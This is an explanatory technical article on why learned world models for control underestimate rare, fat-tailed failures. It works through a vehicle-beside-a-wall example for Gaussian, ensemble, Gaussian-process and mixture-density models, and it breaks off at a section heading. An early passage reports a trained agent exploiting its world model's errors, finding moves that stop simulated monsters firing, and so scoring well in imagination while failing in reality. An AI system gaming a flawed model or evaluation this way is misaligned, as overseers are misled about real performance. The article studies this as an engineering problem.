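# Why learned world models miss rare failures: Gaussian, mixture and Parzen fits to fat-tailed dynamics

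## World models, their use in control, and what a tail is

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of a system from its present state and an action. For a car, the state might be position, heading and speed, and the action a steering angle and a pedal position. The model then predicts the car's position, heading and speed a tenth of a second later. Engineers used to write models of this kind by hand from the physics, and often still do, but a world model is learned from recorded experience and is usually a neural network. A controller uses its predictions to choose actions. When a bad choice can wreck the machine or hurt someone, the controller needs the probabilities of unlikely next states as well as the most likely one. A model that closely matches everyday behaviour can get those probabilities wrong by many orders of magnitude.

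The idea of a world model is older than deep learning. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the idea popular again. In that paper's system, one network compresses each camera image into a short vector, a second predicts the next vector given the action, and a very small controller uses the output of both to choose actions.

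### A learned transition distribution

The same action from the same state can lead to different next states, for example when a gust arrives or a wheel crosses a wet patch. A world model therefore has to learn the transition distribution p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability (or, for continuous states, the probability density) of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. We write the learned version as p_θ(s′|s,a), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The residual is the difference between the actual next state and the centre of the model's prediction.

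Cameras do not measure the state s directly, so in most current systems an encoder first compresses images and other sensor readings into a vector, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state. Rare events are still a problem, and the problem is harder to inspect because the latent vector is not in physical units such as metres or degrees.

Training needs only a log of past steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. The usual loss is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the next state in the log, averaged over the N logged steps.

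NLL(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

An optimiser adjusts θ until this average stops falling. Squared-error loss is a special case that corresponds to a Gaussian of fixed width, as Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which generate a prediction by gradually removing noise, minimise a denoising error instead.

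With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, NLL is smallest when p_θ equals p. But it weights each kind of event by how often that event occurs. Suppose a failure has a true probability of one in 100,000 per step, and the model assigns it a probability 10¹⁰ times smaller. The average loss rises by only 0.00001 × ln(10¹⁰), or about 0.0002, and a slight improvement in predicting ordinary steps outweighs that.

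### Planning, policy training and filtering

A controller can chain predictions by sampling s′ from the model, feeding it back in with the next action, and repeating this for some number of steps. The resulting trajectory is called an imagined rollout, and nearly everything controllers do with world models depends on such rollouts.

In planning, the controller generates many candidate action sequences at every time step, rolls each one out, scores the imagined trajectories and takes the first action of the best sequence. Then it observes the real state and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control, or MPC.

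A policy (a function from states to actions) can also learn by trial and error inside a world model instead of the real environment. Training favors policies that score well in the model, which can include policies whose failures the model never generates. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent this way for a video game in which it has to dodge fireballs. In their first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When they sampled the model's predictions at a low "temperature", a setting that suppresses the less likely outcomes, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps inside the model but 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for random play. At a temperature of 1.15, which exaggerates the randomness, the agent averaged 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the real game.

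Such errors affect planning and policy training differently. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that planning uses predictions to choose the immediate action, whereas learning in imagination carries prediction errors through every policy update. A planner at least gets a new observation before its next decision.

The remaining use is filtering, in which another policy performs the task and a safety filter checks each action it proposes. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes the version that works on latents. A value function, trained on imagined rollouts, estimates the worst safety margin the system will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the value at the predicted next latent is above a threshold, the proposed action goes ahead; otherwise a backup policy takes over. If the world model is optimistic, it predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions,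 and the filter steps in too late. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the threshold from the scores of held-out unsafe actions, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action only with a small chosen probability. This guarantee holds only if the hazards met in use resemble the held-out ones.

These uses have moved beyond research. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes world models used as simulators, as a basis for planning and reinforcement learning, and as sources of synthetic training data. In March 2026, comma.ai released *openpilot 0.11*, a version of its driver-assistance software. The company trained the driving policy entirely inside a world model, using a method from *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), and trained the world model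 on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. NVIDIA built its OmniDreams model for testing driving policies in rare scenarios, where the policy's actions affect the simulated scene.

World models have more uses in robotics. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists generating training data, acting as policies, providing practice environments and estimating long-run returns, and then adds evaluating finished policies. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a large example of evaluation, in which a team tested Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on the video model Veo and probed them for unsafe behaviour. The harm from a missing tail is hardest to notice in evaluation, because a policy that would fail on the real robot passes the simulated test.

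Waymo (2026) uses a world model to simulate events that its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Its engineers can request these scenes in plain language. This helps them test what the car would do, but it doesn't mean the model generates such scenes as often as they occur in reality, and some safety requirements depend on that rate.

### Chance constraints

Few controllers can promise that nothing will ever go wrong. If disturbances have no upper limit, no finite margin covers them all, and a strict guarantee is usually out of reach, as Ye and Tang (2026), in *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, observe. The standard compromise is a chance constraint, a requirement that the system break a safety limit with at most a stated small probability ε. For a limit on a single quantity it reads

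P(cᵀs ≤ y_max) ≥ 1 − ε, at every step,

where the vector c picks the quantity out of the state (a temperature, say, or a position across the lane) and y_max is the limit.

Here ε applies to each step separately, so the risk accumulates over time. A controller that runs ten times a second with ε = 0.0001, and always operates at the edge of what the constraint permits, will break the limit about once every 17 minutes on average. Useful values of ε are therefore very small, and the smaller ε is, the further out in the distribution are the probabilities that determine whether the constraint is met.

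The P in the formula is a probability under the real dynamics, but the controller has to compute it from the learned model p_θ. The controller can therefore satisfy the constraint exactly under its model and still break the limit a thousand times more often than the constraint allows.

### Light, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, where rare large deviations lie. Tails differ in how fast P(|X| > x), the probability of a deviation larger than x, falls as x grows.

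A distribution is light-tailed if that probability falls at least exponentially fast. The Gaussian qualifies easily, and so does anything with a hard upper limit. A heavy-tailed distribution has tail probabilities that fall more slowly than any exponential; the lognormal is a common example. Fat-tailed distributions are the heavy-tailed ones with a power law,

P(|X| > x) ≈ C x^(−α) for large x,

and the exponent α is the tail index. Smaller means heavier. Ye and Tang use a slightly looser definition, regular variation, which replaces the constant C by a function that changes very slowly with x, such as a logarithm. A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has tail index ν.

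A Gaussian tail probability shrinks by a factor of more than a million between three standard deviations and six. With a power-law tail of α = 3, doubling the distance shrinks the probability by a factor of eight. The largest value in a log also grows differently as data accumulates. With a thousand Gaussian observations it lies around 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and with a million around 4.9. With α = 3, the same increase in data makes the largest value about ten times larger, so the worst disturbance logged so far is a poor guide to how large later ones will be.

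The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. The k-th moment, the mean of |X|^k, equals the integral of k x^(k−1) P(|X| > x) over all positive x. In a power-law tail the integrand behaves like x^(k−1−α), so the integral converges only if k is smaller than α. The variance is therefore infinite when α is below 2 (and, for an exact power law, at 2 as well), and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below. When α is between 2 and 4, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not. Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a tail is, depends on the fourth moment. The problem is easy to miss because any actual sample has a finite kurtosis, though it tends to keep growing as data accumulate.

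Researchers have documented tails heavier than a Gaussian's in several kinds of controlled system, or have good reason to expect them:

- Satellite navigation. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, describe heavy tails as common in clock and orbit-data errors and in errors from reflected signals. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) sorted the errors of GPS and Galileo satellites from 2020 to 2022 one satellite at a time. Some GPS satellites behaved much like a Gaussian, while every Galileo satellite had heavy tails.
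- Industrial processes. Ye and Tang name sensor faults, actuator glitches and operational upsets as their motive. Their chemical reactors are simulated, with Student-t disturbances put in by design, so the evidence concerns what such disturbances do to a controller and not how often plants have them.
- Robot actions. Zhou and colleagues compared the actions that trained policies predicted with those that human demonstrators had taken, and the residuals had heavier tails than a Gaussian on every benchmark they examined.

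"Heavy" in the navigation and robotics work means heavier than Gaussian over the range of the data. Neither field's claims require a power law, and a modest excess of errors beyond three standard deviations does not establish one. The robot residuals come from policies, not world models, but the same problem can affect both. Residuals pooled from many situations can look heavy-tailed even if each situation has Gaussian residuals, because some situations are noisier than others. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by dividing each residual by an estimated scale for that observation. The tails became lighter but stayed heavier than Gaussian. This check is essential for a world model because p(s′|s,a) describes one situation at a time.

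### Fat-tailed disturbances and rare modes

Rare trouble comes in two kinds that call for different remedies. One is an ordinary disturbance of unusual size: the wind that pushes a drone about all day pushes it five times as hard. The other is a rare mode, a separate and seldom-visited outcome such as a tyre losing grip, a gripper dropping its load or a valve sticking. In a rare mode the system follows different dynamics, and the transition distribution has a second part,

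p(s′|s,a) = (1 − π) p₀(s′|s,a) + π p₁(s′|s,a),

where p₀ describes normal operation, p₁ the failure, and π is a small probability that may depend heavily on the state and the action. Hard braking on ice raises it a great deal.

A rare mode need not have a heavy tail in the technical sense. If a car slides at most two metres when it loses grip, and does so once in 10,000 steps, the distribution of its position is bounded and therefore light-tailed. The slide is still dangerous, and a correct estimate of the tail index would not reveal the danger.

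When a disturbance is fat-tailed, ordinary data contain information about the extremes. Moderately large residuals lie on the same curve as huge ones, so a model with the right tail shape can extrapolate, provided the power law continues beyond the data. No such curve connects gripping to sliding, so a thousand hours of driving on dry asphalt contain almost no information about p₁, however carefully one fits the residuals. That information has to come from deliberate tests, physics or a simulator, or else the model has to reserve some probability for outcomes missing from the log.

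Ye and Tang assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which is reasonable for many shocks. But a tyre that has lost its grip at one step will probably still be sliding at the next, and a model that treats the slide as a single large residual will predict an immediate recovery.

Large systems usually have both kinds, and it can be impossible to tell them apart when a log contains only a few extreme points.

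### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be wide because the world is variable or because the model has had too little data. Variability that no further data would remove is called aleatoric uncertainty, and limited knowledge that more evidence might reduce is called epistemic uncertainty. A fat tail is aleatoric, since a billion logged gusts would fix its index α very precisely but leave the gusts just as variable. Not knowing whether α is 2.5 or 4 is epistemic uncertainty, as is not knowing π.

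In the tail, the randomness of a disturbance is hard to separate from uncertainty about its parameters. Even if the disturbance is exactly Gaussian, someone who estimates its mean and variance from n observations should, under the standard non-informative prior, predict the next value with a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has a fat tail because the scale is uncertain. A network that outputs a single best-fitting Gaussian leaves out that uncertainty.

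Ignorance about modes is worse, because the model may contain no sign of it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. A pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle is improbable, but whether the car may accelerate depends on that possibility. The paper argues that if the model has no branch for the pedestrian, better calibration of its existing branches will not add one.

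A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several networks on the same log and see where their predictions differ. Cao and Bansal tried this on a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories from a normal surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed low across the whole state space, including the slippery zone, and the filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. The networks made similar wrong predictions in the zone because they had all learned from the same trajectories.

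## Gaussian predictions

For a continuous state, the most common choice of p_θ(s′|s,a) is a Gaussian. The network takes in s and a and outputs a mean and a variance for each component of the next state. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call this a common choice, and a reasonable one if the system's randomness has a single peak. But many fat-tailed distributions also have a single peak, so a system can meet this condition and still have tails that a Gaussian fits badly. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), on robots that explore without entering unsafe states, restricts transitions to Gaussians to make the problem feasible, and notes that this assumption is common in robotics.

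### Maximum likelihood matches two moments

Take n logged residuals x₁, …, xₙ from one situation and fit a single Gaussian to them. The average NLL is

NLL(μ, σ²) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (1/2σ²) · (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)².

Write m for the average of the residuals and v for their variance. The last factor then splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = v + (m − μ)².

So the loss depends on the log only through its mean m and variance v. For any σ, the loss is smallest at μ = m. There, its derivative with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²) − v/(2σ⁴), which is zero at σ² = v. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian therefore has the same mean and variance as the data.

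Suppose one log contains only residuals of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, a second contains Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a third contains fat-tailed noise of variance 1. All three give the same fitted Gaussian and even the same final loss. The probability of a residual more than k fitted standard deviations above the mean then comes from the formula for the Gaussian tail,

Q(k) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ₖ^∞ e^(−z²/2) dz ≈ e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π)) for large k.

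At k = 5, Q is 0.00000029 for every log. More data make the estimates of the mean and variance more precise but do not change Q.

### A vehicle beside a wall

In our example, a vehicle drives along a wall and holds a fixed distance from it. Ten times a second a disturbance pushes the vehicle sideways, and the controller corrects the displacement before the next one. The disturbances are independent and follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so their tail index α is 3. This distribution has variance 3, so we divide the disturbances by √3 to give them a standard deviation σ of 1. If σ were 2 cm, a wall at 5σ would be 10 cm from the vehicle's side.

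The scaled disturbance X, measured in units of σ, has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Integrating from x to infinity gives the probability that one disturbance carries the vehicle more than x towards the wall:

P(X > x) = ½ − (1/π) [arctan x + x/(1 + x²)].

For large x this is close to 0.21/x³, the expected power law.

Now fit a Gaussian to a log long enough that the fit finds the right mean, 0, and the right standard deviation, 1.

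| Distance to wall | True probability per step | Fitted Gaussian | True value ÷ Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.091 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 2σ | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| 3σ | 0.0069 | 0.0013 | 5 |
| 4σ | 0.0031 | 0.000032 | 97 |
| 5σ | 0.0016 | 0.00000029 | 5,600 |
| 10σ | 0.00021 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. With the wall at 5σ, the vehicle goes past the limit about 58 times an hour, but the Gaussian predicts one such event about every 97 hours.

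The two tail curves cross near 2.1σ, and below that the Gaussian overstates the risk. As a result, the model passes a popular test of probabilistic models, which counts how many outcomes fall inside the predicted 95% interval, μ ± 1.96σ. In this example 95.7% do, so the interval even looks slightly too wide. The 99% interval contains only 97.9% of outcomes, a shortfall an engineer with a few thousand steps would notice. But that is only about twice as many misses as expected, which gives little hint that the Gaussian understates the risk at the wall by a factor of 5,600.

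Widening the Gaussian doesn't solve the problem, because it corrects the probability at only one distance. Matching the true probability beyond 5σ would require a standard deviation of 1.7σ. The wider Gaussian would then put 12% of outcomes beyond 2σ, six times the true share, and about two in a billion beyond 10σ, where the true share is one in 4,800. It would also raise the average NLL by 0.2, so ordinary training would undo the change.

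Estimating the variance from real logs makes the Gaussian's predictions a little worse. The fourth moment of these disturbances is infinite, so the typical error of the sample variance shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). The sample variance is also below the true variance in most logs, because the few enormous disturbances that would raise it are usually missing.

### A rare mode hardly widens the fit

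Suppose instead that the ordinary disturbances really are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, but that with probability 1 in 10,000 per step something fails and throws the vehicle an extra 20σ towards the wall. At 10 Hz this happens every 17 minutes or so. In units of σ, the variance of the combined disturbance is

1 + 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 20² ≈ 1.04,

so the fitted standard deviation is 1.02, a rise of 2%. The fitted mean moves by 0.002.

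The fitted Gaussian assigns a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵ to a displacement of 20σ or more. For a wall at 5σ, it now predicts one exceedance every 58 hours instead of every 97, but the failures alone cause 3.6 per hour. The failures raise the average training loss by only ½ ln 1.04, or about 0.02, which is easy to miss on a loss curve.

### Networks that output their own variance

A constant σ is a poor description of a vehicle that runs steadily on asphalt and shakes on gravel. Statisticians call noise whose variance depends on the situation heteroscedastic, and the usual way to model it is to let the network output σ²(s,a) along with μ(s,a). Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe training such a network by NLL as the de facto standard. For one logged step, the gradients of the loss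 are

with respect to μ: (μ − s′)/σ²

with respect to σ²: (σ² − (s′ − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

Both average to zero over many steps with the same s and a when μ and σ² are the mean and variance of s′ in that situation. This is moment matching again, done separately for each situation.

A variance network is worth using, since it can remove the problem entirely when pooled residuals look heavy-tailed only because the log mixes data from gravel and asphalt. It doesn't help in the wall example, where the disturbances have the same distribution at every state. The best σ there is 1 everywhere, so the table doesn't change.

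A variance network may not reach even this optimum. The gradient for μ contains a factor 1/σ², so the steps that the network predicts badly, and therefore gives a large σ, have the least influence on its mean. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on a sine curve with a little Gaussian noise. The NLL-trained network still had not fitted the whole curve after ten million updates, while one trained on squared error found the best fit in a hundred thousand. On a dataset of an object sliding when pushed, the NLL-trained network fitted the easy steps very accurately and predicted high variance for a long tail of hard ones. The hard steps were the most important, because they recorded the non-trivial physical interactions. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same effect for regression on imbalanced data.

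A controller can at least use high variance on the hard steps as a signal to be careful. But that variance represents as noise something the network could have learned to predict. Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each step's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 this is ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. They found that β = 0.5 was generally the best compromise. β-NLL improves the predicted mean and width, but the predicted distribution is still Gaussian.

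The width can also be too small. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) explains how this happens when a network is large enough to reproduce every training point, including the noise. The residuals on the training data go to zero, and the gradient then pushes the variance towards zero too. Even a small underestimate of the width greatly reduces the predicted probability of tail events. If the model's standard deviation is 20% too small, a wall at 5σ appears to be 6.25 standard deviations away, and the Gaussian probability falls by a further factor of 1,400. The paper proposes fitting the variance on data not used to fit the mean.

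The loss does not constrain the predicted variance in states unlike any in the log. Chua and colleagues saw the variance occasionally collapse to zero or explode in such states, so they confined it to the range it had taken on the training data. This made their system much better behaved, but it also means that on ground rougher than any in the log, the model cannot predict a larger variance than it did for the roughest ground the vehicle has already crossed.

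### Gaussian processes

Before neural networks took over, many researchers learned dynamics with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a function called the kernel sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. The best-known control system of this kind is PILCO, which Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) describe in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*. PILCO assumes that the next state equals an unknown function of state and action plus independent Gaussian noise. For a new state and action, it predicts a Gaussian change in each component of the state, with

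mean = k∗ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y

variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k∗.

Here y is the vector of changes observed in the log, K is the matrix of kernel values between logged inputs, and k∗ is the vector of kernel values between the logged inputs and the new input. k∗∗ is the prior variance at the new input, and σ_w² is the noise variance.

The observed changes y appear in the mean but not in the variance. They can affect the variance only through settings fitted to the whole log, such as σ_w², which has one value per state component for the entire state space. If the log contains one enormous gust, the predicted mean near the state where it occurred moves towards it, σ_w rises slightly everywhere, and the tail is still Gaussian.

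PILCO must also predict several steps ahead. Passing a Gaussian-distributed state through a nonlinear function generally gives a non-Gaussian result, so at each step PILCO replaces the result with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This replacement removes any skewness or second peak.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016) argued in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* that modeling dynamics as a deterministic function plus Gaussian noise severely limits the randomness a model can express. They gave the example of unmeasured gusts of wind on a boat. Their alternative was a neural network that takes a random number as an extra input. On the Wet-Chicken benchmark, where a canoeist does best by paddling close to a waterfall without going over it, policies trained on their best model scored −2.37 on average. Those trained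 on a Gaussian process scored −3.05, the worst of the methods compared. The result fits their argument but doesn't isolate the effect of the noise model, because Gaussian processes also assume smooth dynamics, and the dynamics change abruptly at the waterfall's edge.

Gaussian processes remain common in work that needs proofs, but they become slow and inaccurate when the state has many dimensions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) therefore proves its results for Gaussian processes but uses ensembles of neural networks in practice.

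### Ensembles of Gaussian networks

The system that Chua and colleagues built, called PETS, made such ensembles standard. It trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the log, and each network outputs a Gaussian. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of model in *When to Trust Your Model*, the paper that introduced MBPO. MBPO trains a policy on short imagined rollouts that begin at logged states, and picks one member of the ensemble at random for each predicted step. With B members, the distribution of the next state is

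p(s′|s,a) = (1/B) Σ_b N(s′; μ_b, Σ_b),

where N is the Gaussian density with the mean and covariance that member b predicts.

An ensemble's probability of exceeding a limit is the average of its members' Gaussian tail probabilities, so it can never be larger than the highest of them. Averaging a finite number of light tails also produces a light tail. If five members in the wall example have learned standard deviations of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1, their average probability at 5σ is 0.0000008, with two thirds of it coming from the widest member. This is about three times the single Gaussian's probability and about 1/2,000 of the true probability.

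Even this small gain disappears with more data, because all five members approach the same best-fitting Gaussian. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about the mean and variance, and a million steps of driving along the wall remove nearly all of it. The members then make almost identical predictions, with tail probabilities that are wrong by a factor of 5,600.

Ensembles of this kind are still widely used. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call them a particularly successful architecture and describe a small one-wheeled robot that used one to learn to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot's policy beat a conventional planning controller. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 Gaussian networks on a fixed log and draws its working ensemble from them.

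Some of the 2026 systems use the ensemble for safety. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter entirely on imagined rollouts to avoid both failures and states where the ensemble members disagree. In simulated cart-pole and walking tasks, the filter cut the number of failures during training by two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. They state that this safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever its members agree.

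Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that disagreement is a good indicator of model error, assuming sufficient model capacity. That assumption fails for fat tails. A larger network can make μ and σ depend on the state in more complicated ways, but a Gaussian output cannot represent a Student-t distribution, however large the network is. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar states, but it can fail to indicate the risk of rare, violent disturbances in a familiar state, and a planner that penalises disagreement can miss that risk too.

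Several systems also turn the ensemble back into one Gaussian. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, give it the mean and covariance of the mixture:

Σ̄ = (average of the members' covariances) + (covariance of the members' means).

The first term represents randomness and the second represents ignorance. With a single Gaussian, expected future value can be computed by formula instead of by sampling, which makes training less noisy. In the wall example, using a single Gaussian lowers the probability at 5σ from 0.0000008 back to 0.0000003. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead average the inverses of the covariances, which gives narrower members more weight and lowers the probability to about 0.0000002. They do this because sampling from the full mixture over many steps makes the system look more random than it is. The correction suits the bulk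 of the distribution, where the ensemble is too wide, but the far tail needed more probability.

Gaussian predictions also average over distinct outcomes. If the same action sometimes makes a wheel grip and sometimes makes it slide, the predicted mean lies between the two, at a state that may never occur. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni et al., 2026) replaces the Gaussian with a network that turns random noise into next states, trained so that at least one generated sample lies near each logged outcome. Its agent solved 8 of 14 simulated humanoid tasks, against 4 and 5 for two strong competitors. The tests scored average return, so they show that Gaussian averaging hurts ordinary performance, but they don't measure how well the model predicts rare outcomes. A failure that happens once in 10,000 steps hardly moves the mean, so the problem there is the probability the model assigns to the failure.

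### When a Gaussian is good enough

The average squared distance from a target depends only on the mean and variance of the predicted outcome. If the controller only has to minimise that distance, a Gaussian that matches both gives the exact answer, even under fat-tailed disturbances.

The Gaussian is also adequate for loose safety targets. If the wall example allows an exceedance in 5% of steps, the required distance is 1.64σ under the Gaussian and 1.36σ under the true distribution, so the Gaussian distance is larger than necessary. At 1%, the Gaussian distance is slightly too short, at 2.33σ instead of 2.62σ. At one step in 10,000, it is 3.7σ, but the vehicle needs 12.8σ.

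A Gaussian is adequate for strict targets if the noise is light-tailed over the whole range that matters, or has a hard limit within a few standard deviations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes disturbances with a known bound. Its method predicts with PILCO's formulas and switches to a backup controller when the predicted 99.99% region isn't safely recoverable. The backup controller must work for every disturbance within the bound, so in its home region safety doesn't depend on the Gaussian. A bound alone doesn't justify Gaussian probabilities, because bounded noise can still include a 20σ failure.

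Many safety proofs ask for something a little weaker than Gaussian noise. Noise X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian if there is a number R such that

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every λ.

A Gaussian with standard deviation R meets this limit exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes Gaussian noise and explains how to relax the assumption to sub-Gaussian noise, though this requires far more data over long horizons. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) assumes sub-Gaussian disturbances from the start.

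The rare-mode example is sub-Gaussian once its small mean is subtracted, but only if R is at least about 4.8σ. If a designer set R to the fitted standard deviation of 1.02σ, the sub-Gaussian assumption would be false, and a theorem that relies on it would not apply. For the Student-t disturbances no R works, because the left-hand side is infinite for every λ except zero. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) lists network delays and radar and LiDAR measurements as cases where the sub-Gaussian assumption fails. The paper is about noise in the experiments engineers use to tune a controller, but a world model that learns from the same sensors is trained on data with the same noise.

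## Mixtures of Gaussians

A network can also output several weighted Gaussians, which can represent distinct outcomes and a mix of small and large disturbances. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) introduced this design for problems where one input has several correct outputs. One example was a two-jointed robot arm that can reach the same point with its elbow up or down. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the two sets of joint angles, which makes the hand miss the point.

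Ha and Schmidhuber used a mixture density network to predict the next latent vector in their 2018 world model. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang (2026) also uses one in a latent world model, arguing that an average prediction can hide a rare failure that a mixture can show as a separate component. Whether the failure gets its own component depends on training.

### How a data point trains the components

For one component of the next state, a mixture of K Gaussians has the density

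p_θ(s′|s,a) = Σ_k π_k N(s′; μ_k, σ_k²).

The network computes all the weights π_k, means μ_k and widths σ_k from s and a. It applies the softmax function to raw outputs z_k, π_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so that the weights are positive and add up to 1, and it uses an exponential to keep each width positive. The loss for one logged step is still the NLL, −ln Σ_k π_k N(s′; μ_k, σ_k²).

The gradient depends on how much of the density at the observed s′ comes from each component. This share is the component's responsibility,

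r_k = π_k N(s′; μ_k, σ_k²) / Σ_j π_j N(s′; μ_j, σ_j²).

Bishop derives the gradients, which in one dimension are

with respect to z_k: π_k − r_k

with respect to μ_k: r_k (μ_k − s′)/σ_k²

with respect to ln σ_k: r_k (1 − (s′ − μ_k)²/σ_k²).

The first raises a component's weight when its responsibility r_k is larger than its current weight. The last two are the gradients of an ordinary Gaussian multiplied by r_k, so a data point mostly trains the components that already have the highest responsibility for it.

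For the vehicle beside the wall, consider a mixture with weight 0.95 on a Gaussian of width 0.76σ and weight 0.05 on one of width 3σ, both centred on zero. The wide component's responsibility for a disturbance is 3% at 1σ, 25% at 2σ and 95% at 3σ. The large disturbances therefore determine the wide component almost by themselves, whereas a single Gaussian has to fit them and thousands of small ones with one width.

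At a minimum of the loss, each weight equals the component's average responsibility, and each mean and variance equals the responsibility-weighted mean and variance of the data. Summed over the components, these conditions imply that the whole mixture has the same mean and variance as the data, just as a single Gaussian does, so the extra parameters change only the shape. The hand-picked mixture above also matches the data's variance, since 0.95 × 0.76² + 0.05 × 3² ≈ 1.

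### The far tail of a finite mixture

The probability of a value above x is the weighted sum of the components' Gaussian tails, Σ_k π_k Q((x − μ_k)/σ_k). Let w be the widest component. For any narrower component k, the ratio of its term to that of w behaves like

exp[ −(x²/2)(1/σ_k² − 1/σ_w²) + (a constant times x) ],

and this goes to zero because x² outgrows any multiple of x. Far enough out, then,

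P(X > x) ≈ π_w Q((x − μ_w)/σ_w).

If several components tie for widest, the one whose mean is furthest in the direction of the tail dominates. Either way, the mixture's far tail is that of a single Gaussian, scaled down by its weight.

| Distance to wall | True probability per step | Two-component mixture | True value ÷ mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 3σ | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.9 |
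| 5σ | 0.0016 | 0.0024 | 0.7 |
| 7σ | 0.00060 | 0.00049 | 1.2 |
| 10σ | 0.00021 | 0.000021 | 10 |
| 15σ | 0.000063 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,400 |
| 20σ | 0.000026 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 40 million |

At 5σ, where the single Gaussian underestimated the crossing rate by a factor of 5,600, the mixture overestimates it by about half, which is accurate enough to be usable for a wall at that distance. At 20σ, the vehicle crosses the limit about once an hour, but the mixture predicts one crossing in nearly 5,000 years.

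The mixture does so well at moderate distances because a Student-t distribution is itself a mixture of Gaussians, with infinitely many widths. To generate one disturbance of the running example, draw C from a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, then draw a Gaussian value with width 1/√C. Averaging over C gives

∫₀^∞ √(c/2π) e^(−cx²/2) · √(c/2π) e^(−c/2) dc = (1/2π) ∫₀^∞ c e^(−c(1+x²)/2) dc = 2/(π(1 + x²)²),

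which is the density of the disturbances. Half the steps have a width below 0.65σ, about 1% have a width above 3σ, and one in 3,800 has a width above 10σ. There is no largest width. A finite mixture replaces this endless range with K values, so it can follow the power law only up to a few times the largest of them.

Adding components extends the range over which the mixture is accurate. A third Gaussian with width 10σ and weight 0.0012 would bring the probabilities at 10σ and 20σ to within a few percent of the truth, though the probability at 60σ would still be nearly a million times too small. The new component reaches about three times as far as the previous widest one, but its weight is about 40 times smaller, so the log has to be about 40 times longer to contain as many examples from it.

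### What the approximation theorems promise

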